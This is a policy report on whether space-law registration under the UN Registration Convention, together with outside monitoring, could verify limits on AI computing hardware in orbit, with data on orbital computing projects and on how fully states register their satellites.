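# Registration, Inspection and Monitoring in Space Law: Could They Verify Computing Beyond Earth?

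## What verification requires, and what computing is planned beyond Earth

International space law is the body of treaties and United Nations practice that governs what states do in outer space. Most of it dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when governments did nearly all the launching. It requires states to register the objects they launch and gives them a right to visit one another's installations on the Moon. However, states learn most of what they know about each other's spacecraft by watching with their own radars, telescopes and satellites.

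Since 2025, companies and laboratories have been flying computers for artificial intelligence (AI) in orbit, and several want to fly many more. This matters for any international agreement on AI, because one of the more practical ways to restrain the technology is to limit, or at least monitor, the computing it runs on. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force for computers in space or on the ground. If states signed one, they would want to know that nobody was evading it by using computers in orbit a few hundred kilometres up. How much could they learn from registration, visits and outside monitoring?

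### What it takes to check an agreement

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It requires a rule precise enough that the parties can tell when it has been broken. "No large computers in orbit" would be too vague, because nearly every satellite carries a processor and the rule doesn't define "large". Each party then declares what it has, and the others compare the declaration with what they can observe from outside using their own sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Inspectors check what can't be seen from outside. Because the evidence will sometimes be ambiguous, the parties also need somewhere to ask for an explanation, a deadline for the answer, and a procedure to follow if the answer is unconvincing.

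These parts don't work well alone. A declaration that nobody can compare with anything is just a more detailed promise. Without a declaration, analysts may see a large satellite with big solar panels but have no statement about it to test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, assesses declarations for correctness, meaning whether what a state declared is true, and completeness, meaning whether it declared everything it should have. Iraq before 1991 is the standard example of the difference. IAEA inspectors found the declared fuel where Iraq said it was, while Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they were visiting. Completeness is usually harder to check, because inspectors can go to the declared sites to confirm what a state declared but may not know where to look for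 what it left out.

A satellite is much harder to hide than a workshop because it passes over other countries' sensors many times a day. But detecting a satellite does not by itself reveal what is inside it.

### The two treaties and the two UN bodies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic rules for states' activities in space. More than 110 states are parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty binds states, and applies to a company such as SpaceX only through the state responsible for it. Its best-known rule, Article II, bars states from claiming any part of space as their territory. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*, an opinion piece on orbital AI, cites Article II to argue that a few countries' companies should not fill up an orbit that belongs to everyone.

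The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, has fewer parties, somewhat over seventy, but they include the main spacefaring states. Its purpose is to let people work out whose a given space object is. Each party keeps a national register of the objects it launches and sends the United Nations a short entry on each one.

States negotiate space law in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which has over a hundred member states and drafted both of these treaties. The committee works by consensus, so one objecting state can hold up a text. Its recommendations are not binding, and a state takes on a legal duty only when it joins a treaty.

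UNOOSA, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs in Vienna, is the committee's secretariat. It also maintains the UN Register, the public list of space objects, using information that states submit. It has no inspectors or radars.

### What is flying now

The first satellite to carry a top-end AI chip was Starcloud-1, from the American startup Starcloud. It weighs about 60 kilograms, is roughly the size of a small refrigerator, and holds one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands. It launched on 2 November 2025, and The Space Review credits the company with training the first AI model in space a month later. SatNOGS, a public database of satellites and their radio signals, lists the satellite as operational in its entry *STARCLOUD-1* and gives its orbit as of 26 November 2026, but has no decoded data from it for the previous 30 days. Anyone can use the entry to locate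 the H100, but not to tell whether it is switched on.

China has more computing hardware in orbit. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads a project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation, whose first 12 satellites reached orbit in May 2025. Their combined capacity is 5 quadrillion operations per second, according to a page on Hangzhou's city government site, *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). A single H100 chip performs very roughly 1 to 2 quadrillion, depending on the number format, so the 12 satellites together have the capacity of a handful of H100s. The largest data centres on Earth hold hundreds of thousands of such chips.

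The satellites were nonetheless running 20 AI models by July 2026, including one that interprets images of the ground and has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). An earlier report on the same site, *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026), describes that model surveying 189 square kilometres of north-west China and picking out stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. It also describes working links among six of the satellites, which matter because small computers can share a large job only if data moves quickly between them.

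Most of this computing consists of satellites processing their own images and measurements. That is quite different from an orbital data centre in the strict sense, which is a satellite or group of satellites whose main job is to run computations for users. A rule about orbital data centres would have to specify whether Three-Body counts as one.

The satellites are easy to double-count. Three-Body's first 12 are also group 01 of a second programme, Star-Compute, because Zhejiang Lab developed them with the satellite company ADA Space, as the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 explains in *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天，太空计算时代真的来了* (2026). Three-Body gained two more satellites in July 2026 and Star-Compute eight more on 14 October. Adding the two programmes' totals gives 34, but there are only 22 satellites because the first 12 are counted twice. A third Chinese project, Tiansuan, had begun launching by July,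 according to Reuters' *Shanghai Xingshu launches first constellation of its space-based computing project* (2026).

### What is only built, licensed or announced

The largest computing projects planned beyond Earth have not been built yet. The biggest is SpaceX's Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, authorised up to one million Starmind satellites as data centres. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first one under the licence, as Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). She also cites the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, which lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. Five of the nine are American and need FCC approval, and so far only SpaceX has it.

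The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

ADA Space is already building satellites. Five more for its Star-Compute network came off the production line on 13 November 2026 and were waiting for a launch date, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). The company plans to have 2,800 satellites by 2035, with about 1,000 in orbit by 2030. Three-Body aims for roughly 100 satellites by 2027 and 1,000 by 2032.

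Starcloud has raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, points out that the hard part is booking rockets, with SpaceX's Falcon 9 due to retire in 2028. Starcloud has also announced a computing payload for lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

### Could it work at scale?

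The main doubt is about heat. Data centres on Earth get rid of it through air and water, but a satellite can only radiate it. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. She found no clear technical proof of concept as of June 2026.

A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 300 kelvin, near room temperature, a flat panel radiating from both faces sheds around 830 watts per square metre, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. An area of 200,000 square metres would therefore shed about 165 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s, which would be a very large data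 centre to build as a single structure. A 27-kilowatt satellite needs only about 33 square metres.

The reply to the doubt about cooling is more or less that if the computing is spread over many satellites, no single radiator has to be enormous. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC, lists radiative cooling among the system's advantages. ADA Space is testing the engineering on satellites launched in October, which carry oversized fold-out radiators and a liquid cooling loop in the 10-kilowatt class, enough for perhaps a dozen H100s, according to 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). When the article appeared, the company had only just launched them and promised results later.

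Split-up radiators still add mass that must be launched, so removing heat adds to the cost. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip to estimate that one gigawatt of capacity costs about $135.6 billion over five years in orbit, against $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips. The orbital estimate assumes launches at $1,600 per kilogram. Cheaper launches alone would not close the gap, since even at $1 per kilogram the orbital cost is $58.9 billion. To bring that cost down to $15.4 billion, roughly equal to the cost on the ground, the model requires launches at $30 per kilogram, satellite hardware at less than half its present cost per watt, nearly three times as much power per kilogram of satellite, more time in sunlight, and chips and solar cells that rarely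 fail.

One of those inputs looks pessimistic. In the base case, satellites are in sunlight 60% of the time, but the orbits Smith describes for these systems follow the line between day and night and get almost continuous sun. Correcting for that would narrow the gap, but by much less than a factor of eight.

Large-scale computing in orbit looks possible but expensive for now, and cost may not decide whether it gets built. NSDPI suggests that governments might accept the higher price for computers that are physically out of reach and hard to knock out in one strike. A state that wanted to keep its computing away from inspectors might accept it too.

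### Four questions about a computing facility

If states agreed to limit or monitor AI computing, a verifier would want to know four things about any facility: whether it exists (existence), how much it can compute (capacity), who runs it (control), and what it runs (use).

Existence comes first because a limit means little if part of the hardware is missing from the count. This is where completeness bites.

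The amount of computation used to train a model is one of the better rough guides to how capable it can become, so computing capacity is a natural place to set a limit. The number of satellites is a poor substitute. ADA Space's 2,800 satellites are to include 2,400 for inference (running finished models) and 400 for training new ones. According to 温 (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用*, the 400 are to have ten times the total capacity of the 2,400, or about 60 times as much per satellite. Published totals are also unreliable. One of the Hangzhou reports gives the finished Three-Body constellation's capacity as 100 quintillion operations per second, while 戴 (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*, puts it at 1 quintillion. Such figures can differ without anyone lying, because operations on short, imprecise numbers take much less computing power than operations on long ones,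 but a treaty limit would not work with a hundredfold disagreement.

Control is about who has to answer for the facility. This is fairly simple for Starcloud-1, because one company flies one satellite. It is more complicated for Three-Body, because Zhejiang Lab has a control centre for the constellation, but 戴 reports that its policy is not to make or own satellites and to leave that to companies, universities and other institutes. An agreement would have to specify which of them must answer questions about the facility and which state is responsible for them.

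Verifiers need to know how the chips are used because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and an agreement might well restrict only training. Use can also change faster than anything else they need to know. In November 2025, ADA Space uploaded Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by radio to satellites that had been in orbit since May. A declaration of use made at launch would have been out of date within six months, with no visible change to the satellites.

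## What the Registration Convention makes states disclose

A verifier needs a declaration to start from, and the closest thing to one in space law is the report required by the Registration Convention. Each party must report every object it launches into orbit or beyond, but the report fits on one line of a table, and only one item in it concerns the object's purpose.

### From a request to a duty

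States were reporting satellites to the UN long before a treaty required it. Part B of the UN General Assembly's resolution 1721, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (December 1961), called on states that launch objects to "furnish information promptly" for a public registry. It didn't specify what information, so each government could decide how much to send.

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* turned that request into a duty and fixed which items must be reported and which state must report them. It is looser on timing than resolution 1721 B, asking for information "as soon as practicable" rather than "promptly". States outside the Convention can still report under the resolution, and the UN keeps a separate register for them. Di Pippo (2016), then director of UNOOSA, noted in *Registration of Space Objects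 with the United Nations Secretary-General* that no state had told the UN it saw a legal difference between the Convention and the resolution.

COPUOS's legal subcommittee worked on registration from 1962, according to UNOOSA's *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1974. UNOOSA lists negotiating papers including French proposals from 1968, a Canadian draft from 1972, two joint Canadian and French drafts, and American and Argentine drafts from 1973. The subcommittee agreed on a text in May 1974. The full committee adopted it on 5 July after cutting a mention of the unfinished Moon treaty from the preamble, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1974). The United Nations report on the General Assembly debate that October shows that Britain's amendments concerned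 one word in Article VI and the dates of some earlier treaties.

Twelve years of work produced so short a list partly because the drafters, as Di Pippo explains, drew on what states had already been sending voluntarily. She calls this common practice "though not necessarily best" practice. Governments could then switch to the new register without changing their habits much.

The treaty's purpose also kept the list of required disclosures short. Its preamble refers to the 1968 agreement on returning astronauts and space objects and the 1972 convention on liability for damage. If part of a satellite lands on a farm, the farmer's government needs to know whose satellite it was but has little need to know what it did.

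The text also needed consensus, so the United States and the Soviet Union both had to accept it, and both were flying reconnaissance satellites that they did not want to describe. The papers include a 1974 Canadian proposal on marking space objects. The final treaty contains no duty to mark them, which suggests that some more ambitious ideas were dropped.

Article X put a review of the Convention on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. Perek (1998), in *The 1976 Registration Convention*, recounts that states proposed improvements to the text in 1986, but the view prevailed that they should leave it alone. A review conference can still be held if a third of the parties request it and a majority agrees, and it would have to take account of new technology.

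### Which state has to register

Article I defines a launching State as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A satellite can have two or three launching States. In June 2025, for instance, three Hawk satellites, which an American company uses to locate radio transmitters, launched from New Zealand. New Zealand was a launching State because the rocket left from its territory, but the United States registered the satellites.

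Article II requires the launching States to decide among themselves which one will register the object. It sets no deadline for their decision and no default if they fail to agree. The State they choose becomes the State of registry and keeps jurisdiction and control over the object.

It is unclear whether a state "procures" a launch when a private company based there buys one. The Netherlands has denied that it is the State of registry for satellites owned by New Skies, a company located there. The same ambiguity could affect an orbital data centre if its owner were in one country and its rocket left from another. Each government could claim that the other was responsible for registering it, and the Convention doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

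Companies can't register satellites themselves. UNOOSA's *Resources and Reference Material for States & Organizations* explains that valid submissions come only from governments, or from international organisations that have accepted the Convention's duties. Neither SpaceX nor Zhejiang Lab can therefore register the satellites of their respective constellations, Starmind and Three-Body.

Each state also keeps its own national register and decides what goes in it. A government could therefore record the number and type of chips on every satellite without any change to the treaty. But other states might never see those details, because Article III requires "full and open access" only to the UN Register.

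### What the UN must receive

Under Article IV, the State of registry owes the UN five items about each object:

1. the launching State or States
2. a designator or registration number
3. the date and place of launch
4. four basic figures describing the orbit
5. the object's general function

The list leaves out the object's mass, power supply and operator. Mass and power would give a verifier at least a rough upper limit on how much computing a satellite could do, and the operator's name would help establish who runs it.

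States must supply the five items "as soon as practicable", which sets no maximum delay. Perek, an astronomer, found that governments tended to send announcements in batches, and suggested that they were following a rule of "as soon as convenient". Slow filing seems to be largely a choice, since governments could move much faster when a satellite was about to fall to Earth. In February 1983, the Soviet Union sent its notice about Cosmos 1402 on the day the satellite came down.

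After its first report on a space object, a state has few duties under Article IV. It must notify the UN, "to the greatest extent feasible", when the object is no longer in Earth orbit, and it may send other information "from time to time". It doesn't have to report that a satellite still in orbit has a new function. A government could therefore choose whether to report a change like ADA Space's upload of a general-purpose language model to satellites already in orbit.

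Under Article V, if an object is marked with its designator or registration number, the State of registry must report the marking. Perek points out that even a compulsory mark would be of little help in orbit, because satellites are too far away and move too fast for anyone to read it. A mark would be more useful on wreckage.

Article VI is the only part of the Convention that obliges states to help one another investigate. It applies when a party can't identify an object that has damaged it, or that may be "of a hazardous or deleterious nature". Other parties, particularly those with tracking facilities, must then help as far as feasible, on terms the states involved must negotiate.

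To use Article VI to investigate a suspected data centre, a government would have to argue that the computer itself was hazardous, which would be a weak argument if the satellite was otherwise behaving normally. Even if the argument succeeded, the other parties would only have to help identify the object, not explain what was running on it.

### One line of the American list

The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025), document ST/SG/SER.E/1302, contains the American entries for May and June 2025. The first one is for a Starlink satellite, part of SpaceX's broadband network:

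| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| International designation | 2025-091A | An object from the 91st launch of 2025 |
| Name | Starlink-33932 | The satellite's name |
| Date of launch | 2 May 2025 | |
| Location of launch | AFETR | The US Air Force Eastern Test Range, in Florida |
| Nodal period | 94.26 minutes | Time from one northbound crossing of the equator to the next |
| Inclination | 43 degrees | Tilt of the orbit relative to the equator |
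| Apogee | 483 km | Greatest altitude |
| Perigee | 482 km | Lowest altitude |
| General function | C | See the key below |
| Date of decay | – | Still in orbit on 31 May 2025 |

The American table has no column for the launching State, the first item listed in Article IV. A covering note describes the objects as launched by the United States, but adds that the country is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers. Under Article I, only a launching State can be a State of registry. The United States is therefore registering more than the treaty requires. This is helpful, but it means that an entry doesn't establish which states are legally launching States.

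For practical purposes, the four orbital figures give only three independent facts, the size, shape and tilt of the orbit, because the period can be calculated from the average altitude. For an orbit around the Earth, the period is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the average distance from the Earth's centre and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²). Adding the average altitude of 482.5 km to the Earth's radius of 6,378 km gives a ≈ 6,861 km, so T is about 5,655 seconds, or 94.26 minutes, which matches the period in the table.

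To point a telescope at the satellite, an observer would also need to know which way the orbit faces, where its lowest point is, and where the satellite was at a stated time, none of which the filing contains. Perek adds that the figures go out of date whenever a satellite manoeuvres, and gradually become less accurate even when it doesn't.

The launch of 28 May 2025 put up 27 Starlink satellites, and their registration entries all give the same period, inclination, apogee and perigee. Only the names and designations differ. If one satellite had carried a rack of AI chips instead of radio equipment, its entry could have looked the same.

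The UN doesn't check any of this information. It reproduces the data "in the form in which they were received", according to a footnote in the UN document.

### Almost everything is code C

The American list comes with a key to its function codes:

- **A:** spacecraft investigating spaceflight techniques and technology
- **B:** spacecraft for research and exploration of the upper atmosphere or outer space
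- **C:** spacecraft for "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications"
- **D:** spent boosters and manoeuvring stages, shrouds and other non-functional objects
- **E:** reusable space transportation systems

The codes are the United States' own, since the Convention requires states to report each object's general function but doesn't define any categories. All but one of the roughly 750 newly reported objects in the filing are code C. The exception, a crewed flight to the International Space Station called Axiom-4, is code E.

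Code C covers the Starlink satellites and their competitor Kuiper, Amazon's broadband network, as well as a GPS satellite, a satellite radio broadcaster, and the Hawk satellites, which detect radio transmitters. It also covers three satellites that the filing names only as USA 546, 547 and 548, and shows only that they have practical applications. These three launched in November 2022 but first appear in this filing. Their orbits are close to the altitude where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation.

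Even the distinctions the key does draw aren't reliable. The filing includes three small NASA satellites called EZIE, which study electric currents in the upper atmosphere. Code B seems to fit them well, but the United States filed them under C.

An orbital data centre would fit under code C, because computing for customers is a practical application. Starcloud-1 could arguably go under A as a technology demonstration, but judging by EZIE, C seems more likely. That code would be accurate, but it would also apply to nearly everything else on the list.

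The same format would work badly for Starmind. The roughly 750 objects take up nearly 30 pages, so a million satellites would fill about 40,000 pages, and every line would most likely have a C.

Other governments use words instead of letters, but the words don't necessarily disclose more. Russia registers its military satellites with a stock phrase meaning that they carry out assignments for the Ministry of Defence. Unlike the American code, this identifies the customer, but it doesn't describe the job, so the same phrase could cover a military computing satellite and a military camera.

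China tends to describe its satellites by civilian uses. When it announces launches in the Yaogan series, which outside analysts regard as largely military reconnaissance, it usually mentions uses such as land surveys and crop estimates. For the Three-Body satellites, "Earth observation", "communications" and "technology testing" would be defensible entries, since the satellites take images, exchange data with each other and test new hardware. "Computing" would be the most informative entry, but the Convention doesn't oblige China to choose it.

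### What the UN has asked for since

In December 2007, the General Assembly tried to get fuller entries without amending the treaty. Resolution 62/101, the UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), encourages states to use the same units and international designators. The most relevant provision for computing invites them to send any useful information about an object's function beyond the general function the Convention requires. A government could respond by writing "data centre, 27 kilowatts". The resolution also suggests reporting when a satellite stops working, and it recommends that the state from which a rocket is launched contact the other possible launching States to agree on who registers.

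States don't have to follow resolution 62/101. Its operative verbs are "should" and "could", and its preamble states that nothing in it is an authoritative interpretation of the Convention or a proposal to amend it. So a state that files only a letter C doesn't breach the resolution, and the Convention's wording is no stricter because of it.

It has still changed some practices. UNOOSA produced a model form with separate parts for the treaty items, the recommended additional information and changes of supervision. According to Di Pippo, 23 States of registry had adopted the form by the end of 2016. She also found that most registering states had begun to use common time references and designators. These changes make a register tidier without requiring governments to reveal secrets. States would probably be less willing to disclose details of what a satellite computes.

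A second set of recommendations, on satellite constellations, came in 2023 after two years of work by a COPUOS working group. *The Recommendations of the COPUOS LSC WG 5TRE on Registering Space Objects* (Knur and Schmidt-Tedd, 2024) summarises them: states should help make registration information available sooner, and should add the constellation's owner and operator, web links and contact details.

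Part of the delay occurs at the UN, after states submit their entries. The United States sent its May and June entries on 29 September 2025, and the UN document that published them is dated 23 December, almost three months later.

Naming the owner and operator would help a verifier work out who runs a facility. For Three-Body, an entry could identify Zhejiang Lab and whichever company flies the satellites. But the 2023 recommendations don't bind states either, and they don't cover how much a constellation can compute or what it runs.

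### If someone sells the satellite

Suppose a company in one country launches a computing satellite and sells it two years later to a company in another, which may use it quite differently. Would the Register show the change?

The Convention has no procedure for the sale of a satellite. Only a launching State can be the State of registry, and a State qualifies as a launching State through its part in the launch. If the buyer's country had no part in the launch, it cannot take over the registration under the treaty's definitions. The seller's country then remains the State of registry for a satellite its company no longer runs.

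Governments have improvised, and some satellites have been registered by two states. The imaging satellite SPOT-7 was launched in June 2014, and Azerbaijan bought it in orbit and renamed it Azersky. Azerbaijan registered it in October 2015 under resolution 1721 B, and France registered it a month later under the Convention. Di Pippo counted another 18 objects that two states had registered in a similar way. Anyone adding up satellites from the two registers would count these twice, which would matter if an agreement set a national limit.

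South Korea handled the sale of Koreasat-2 more simply, by notifying the UN that the satellite had passed from Korea Telecom to a company in Bermuda. This is close to what resolution 62/101 recommends, under which the State of registry could report the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any change in the satellite's orbital position or function. A reported change of function would be the most useful of these for verifying computing, but the state would have to volunteer it.

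The owner of a computer in orbit can rent it out instead of selling it. Data centres on Earth routinely do this, and a customer can rent thousands of chips for a month. On a rented satellite, the owner, the operator and the State of registry would stay the same while a different company, possibly in another country, chose what to run. Even a state that followed every recommendation on sales would have no change of ownership to report.

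### If the computer rides on someone else's satellite

A hosted payload is equipment that one organisation puts on another's satellite, where it shares the satellite's power and radio links. This is a cheap way to get hardware into orbit, and it suits computing because a communications satellite already has solar panels and a connection to the ground.

Under Article I, the term "space object" "includes component parts". The most straightforward reading is that a hosted computer is part of the satellite and needs no entry of its own. The State of registry registers the satellite once, with one general function, and can reasonably give the function of the main mission. For example, it can list a satellite as a communications satellite even if there is a computer in a spare bay. If the computer's owner is in a different country, that country may never appear in the entry.

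Di Pippo notes that states have separately registered modules and robotic arms of the International Space Station, which went up on different flights and belong to different partners. States could register a large computing module the same way. But the station is a weaker precedent for a box of chips bolted to a host spacecraft before launch, because the station's parts were launched separately. Resolution 62/101 recommends separate registration for each object in a joint launch, and a box that never leaves its host probably isn't a separate object.

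The host doesn't have to be a working satellite, either. In the 2000s, several small German payloads called Rubin flew attached to spent rocket stages. Although Article I counts launch vehicles and their parts as space objects, Russia has told COPUOS that it doesn't register boosters or upper stages. A stage would be a poor host for a large data centre because it has no big solar panels or radiators unless someone adds them, but a small computer could ride on a stage that its State of registry never reports.

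## How far states comply with registration

Governments register most of the objects they launch, though often late, and some satellites never enter the UN Register. About 94% of objects launched up to the end of 2016 were registered. The share has since fallen, probably in large part because launches have multiplied and registration lags behind.

### Finding what is missing

The Register lists only objects that have been reported, so finding the missing ones requires a second list. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) uses a list of every known payload (satellite or probe) launched since October 1957. Jakhu and his colleagues started from the US military's catalogue of tracked objects, checked it against published information and astronomers' observations, and looked for each payload in the registration documents.

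Their main analysis covers the 7,113 payloads launched by the end of 2014. Governments had registered 6,728 of these, or 94.6%, by July 2017. In a late update covering launches to the end of 2016, governments had registered 7,106 of 7,575 payloads, or 93.8%, by December 2017, leaving 469 unregistered. McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* lists all 469, with the country he thinks should have registered each one.

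Registration rates for recent launches depend heavily on when they are counted. In July 2017, the UN's public pages showed registrations for only 15% of the payloads launched in 2016. By December, nearly three-quarters were registered, with about 60 of the 220 or so still missing. The increase came from a batch of American, Russian and Chinese registrations that UNOOSA had added to its database, not from a change in government practice. Any rate that includes the latest year or two of launches will therefore be lower than the eventual figure.

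A satellite that trackers and astronomers had all missed would be on neither list, so it wouldn't lower the rate. There are probably few of these, since satellites are hard to hide from radar. But McDowell does include one based on a rumour, a secret American satellite called Prowler that was supposedly launched in 1990.

### Why 469 satellites were missing

Governments rarely explain why they left a satellite out, so the reasons are McDowell's best guesses. The table *Unregistered Satellites* sorts all 469 into seven groups:

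| Likely reason | Payloads | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | 30% |
| Launching State considered it outside the rules | 87 | 19% |
| Dispute or confusion over who should register | 76 | 16% |
| State not taking part in registration | 66 | 14% |
| Late filing | 63 | 13% |
| Probable deliberate omission | 20 | 4% |
| Irregular participation, no known reason | 17 | 4% |

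Many of the accidental omissions look like clerical errors. The United States forgot to register the 21 payloads it launched in September and December 2013, and the European Space Agency (ESA) forgot to register its launches from 2011 and 2012. Eleven Soviet satellites from the summer of 1970 are missing, probably because a single document was lost. China omitted 31 small satellites, as well as Shenzhou 9 and 10, which were crewed missions shown on television.

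Another accidental omission was Iridium 33, an American communications satellite that collided with a dead Russian one in 2009. The missing entry made little practical difference, because trackers already knew whose satellite it was.

The 87 payloads that states considered outside the rules include 32 early American satellites that had fallen back to Earth before the UN first asked for registrations in 1961. Leaving out all 87 would raise the registered share to about 95%, but 43 of them are instrument packages or small subsatellites that governments didn't regard as separate payloads. These are the closest equivalent in the data to a box of AI chips carried on someone else's spacecraft.

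In most of the disputes that *Unregistered Satellites* calls "turf wars", each government wanted someone else to register the satellites. The largest group is 42 satellites from INTELSAT and INMARSAT, two intergovernmental communications satellite organisations that later became private companies. INTELSAT never accepted the Convention's duties. Jakhu and colleagues infer from American practice that the United States, where INTELSAT was based, considered the organisation solely responsible for its own satellites. Britain told the UN in 2002 that it was not the launching State for INMARSAT's satellites, although the organisation was based in London. Another 14 satellites belong to Galileo, the European Union's navigation system. ESA acted as technical agent for them, but nobody had registered them by December 2017.

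Disputes like these can leave objects unregistered even when nobody is trying to hide them. Russia built and launched Zarya, the first module of the International Space Station, and the United States owns it. Russia's filing listed the module as registered by the United States, but Jakhu and colleagues couldn't find it in the American documents.

Protostar 1 may be a better guide to what could happen with commercial data centres. France launched this communications satellite in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda-based company, and none of the three governments involved registered it. An orbital data centre could easily have ownership just as complicated.

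Of the 66 payloads in the non-participation group, 45 came from places that had never registered anything, including Iran, Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan. The other 21 went up before their governments started registering. Among the late filers, Israel had 15 unregistered satellites and had last filed in 1995. China had 21 but had filed as recently as 2016, so its satellites were probably just waiting for the next batch of filings.

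### The satellites left out on purpose

The 20 omissions that were probably deliberate matter most for verification. Eight are Soviet: two space weapons tests from 1966 and six unacknowledged planetary probes that got stuck in Earth orbit. China left out six payloads built in Shanghai when it retrospectively registered its older satellites. The other six are military or secret, and include Prowler, China's Kuaizhou-1 and Kuaizhou-2, and a radar satellite that Russia supplied to South Africa.

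The last two are classified American spacecraft that the United States catalogued as debris. Observers have seen satellites in this series manoeuvre, which debris can't do. Four others in the series aren't among the 469 because the United States registered them, though again as debris. Those entries are arguably worse than no entry, because anyone who trusted the Register would mistake a working spacecraft for debris.

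Twenty payloads out of 7,575 is about a quarter of one per cent. The true number could be somewhat higher, because McDowell had to guess at motives. For instance, he lists four American military satellites as accidents, but with a question mark. Even so, neglect and confusion explain far more of the gaps in registration than secrecy does.

One reason for this may be that governments gain little by leaving a satellite out. An entry reveals so little that a state can register a secret satellite and still keep it secret. In August 2013 the United States launched a photographic reconnaissance satellite and registered it under code C, like nearly everything else. The Soviet Union used to describe its military satellites as investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. The Convention does allow states to be more open, as France was when it registered its Elisa satellites, which intercept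 radio signals, as listening microsatellites.

The orbits in the Register are more dependable than the descriptions, with some exceptions. Jakhu and colleagues found orbital figures for 6,041 of the 6,586 registered satellites they checked, or 92%. Many of the omissions are understandable, since 156 satellites had left Earth orbit or were in deep space, and 81 were in geostationary orbits, for which states often give only a longitude. But 237 of the satellites without figures were American. For most of the satellites with figures, the registered orbit closely matches public tracking data.

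Some of the errors are careless. A few American entries seem to give nautical miles instead of kilometres, and in at least one case someone forgot to subtract the radius of the Earth. The entry for USA 197, a classified satellite, is misleading for a different reason. It gives an orbit of 918 by 36,319 km, which the satellite occupied briefly while still attached to its rocket. A few hours later it was in quite a different orbit. The Convention doesn't specify when the figures must apply, and Jakhu and colleagues describe registering such temporary orbits as standard American practice for classified payloads.

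The 93.8% is therefore a measure of completeness. It counts a satellite as registered whether or not its entry is correct.

### The share has fallen since 2017

In November 2023, UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) reported that almost 17,000 satellites had been launched and 15,550 registered, a little over 91%. By February 2026, UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* gave the share as about 85%, down from 88% seven months earlier. These figures may not count exactly the same objects as McDowell's, but they show the registered share falling.

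States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, but launches have grown faster than registrations. ESA (2026), in its annual report on the space environment, counts 4,409 payloads added to Earth orbit that year. McDowell's running tally, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, has 4,526 launched.

The 2,636 satellites registered in 2025 and the 4,409 launched that year are different groups, so the ratio between them, 60%, is not the share of the year's satellites that states registered. The registrations include satellites from earlier years whose paperwork had only just arrived, and a satellite launched in December 2025 had almost no chance of entering the Register before the year ended. Finding the true rate for 2025 would require following that year's satellites for several years and counting how many governments eventually registered.

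The two totals show that the backlog grew by about 1,800 satellites in a year. In early 2026, McDowell's all-time count was 25,356 payloads. If 15% of them were unregistered, the backlog was about 3,800, eight times as many as in December 2017.

Delay could account for half or more of the present gap in registration, without any government having become less diligent. The number of satellites waiting to be registered at any time is roughly the number launched per year multiplied by the average wait in years. With 4,500 satellites launched a year, a five-month wait would leave about 1,900 unregistered even if every government eventually registered everything, and an eight-month wait would leave 3,000. At the 2016 launch rate, an eight-month wait would have left only about 150. These estimates are rough and don't rule out new neglect as well.

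The worldwide registration rate also depends heavily on one country. The United States launched 3,720 of the 4,526 payloads in 2025, or 82%. If it registered all of them and every other government stopped filing, the rate for that year would still be 82%. A high worldwide rate would therefore be of little help to someone looking for a computing satellite from a country that seldom files.

Identifying unregistered objects has also become harder. In 2001 UNOOSA created an online index that gives quick access to registration information and lets governments see which objects remain unregistered. In February 2026 the index was unavailable because of changes to the website's infrastructure. The registration documents were still online, but anyone checking whether a satellite was registered had to search through them. UNOOSA also listed 24 submissions that it was still processing.

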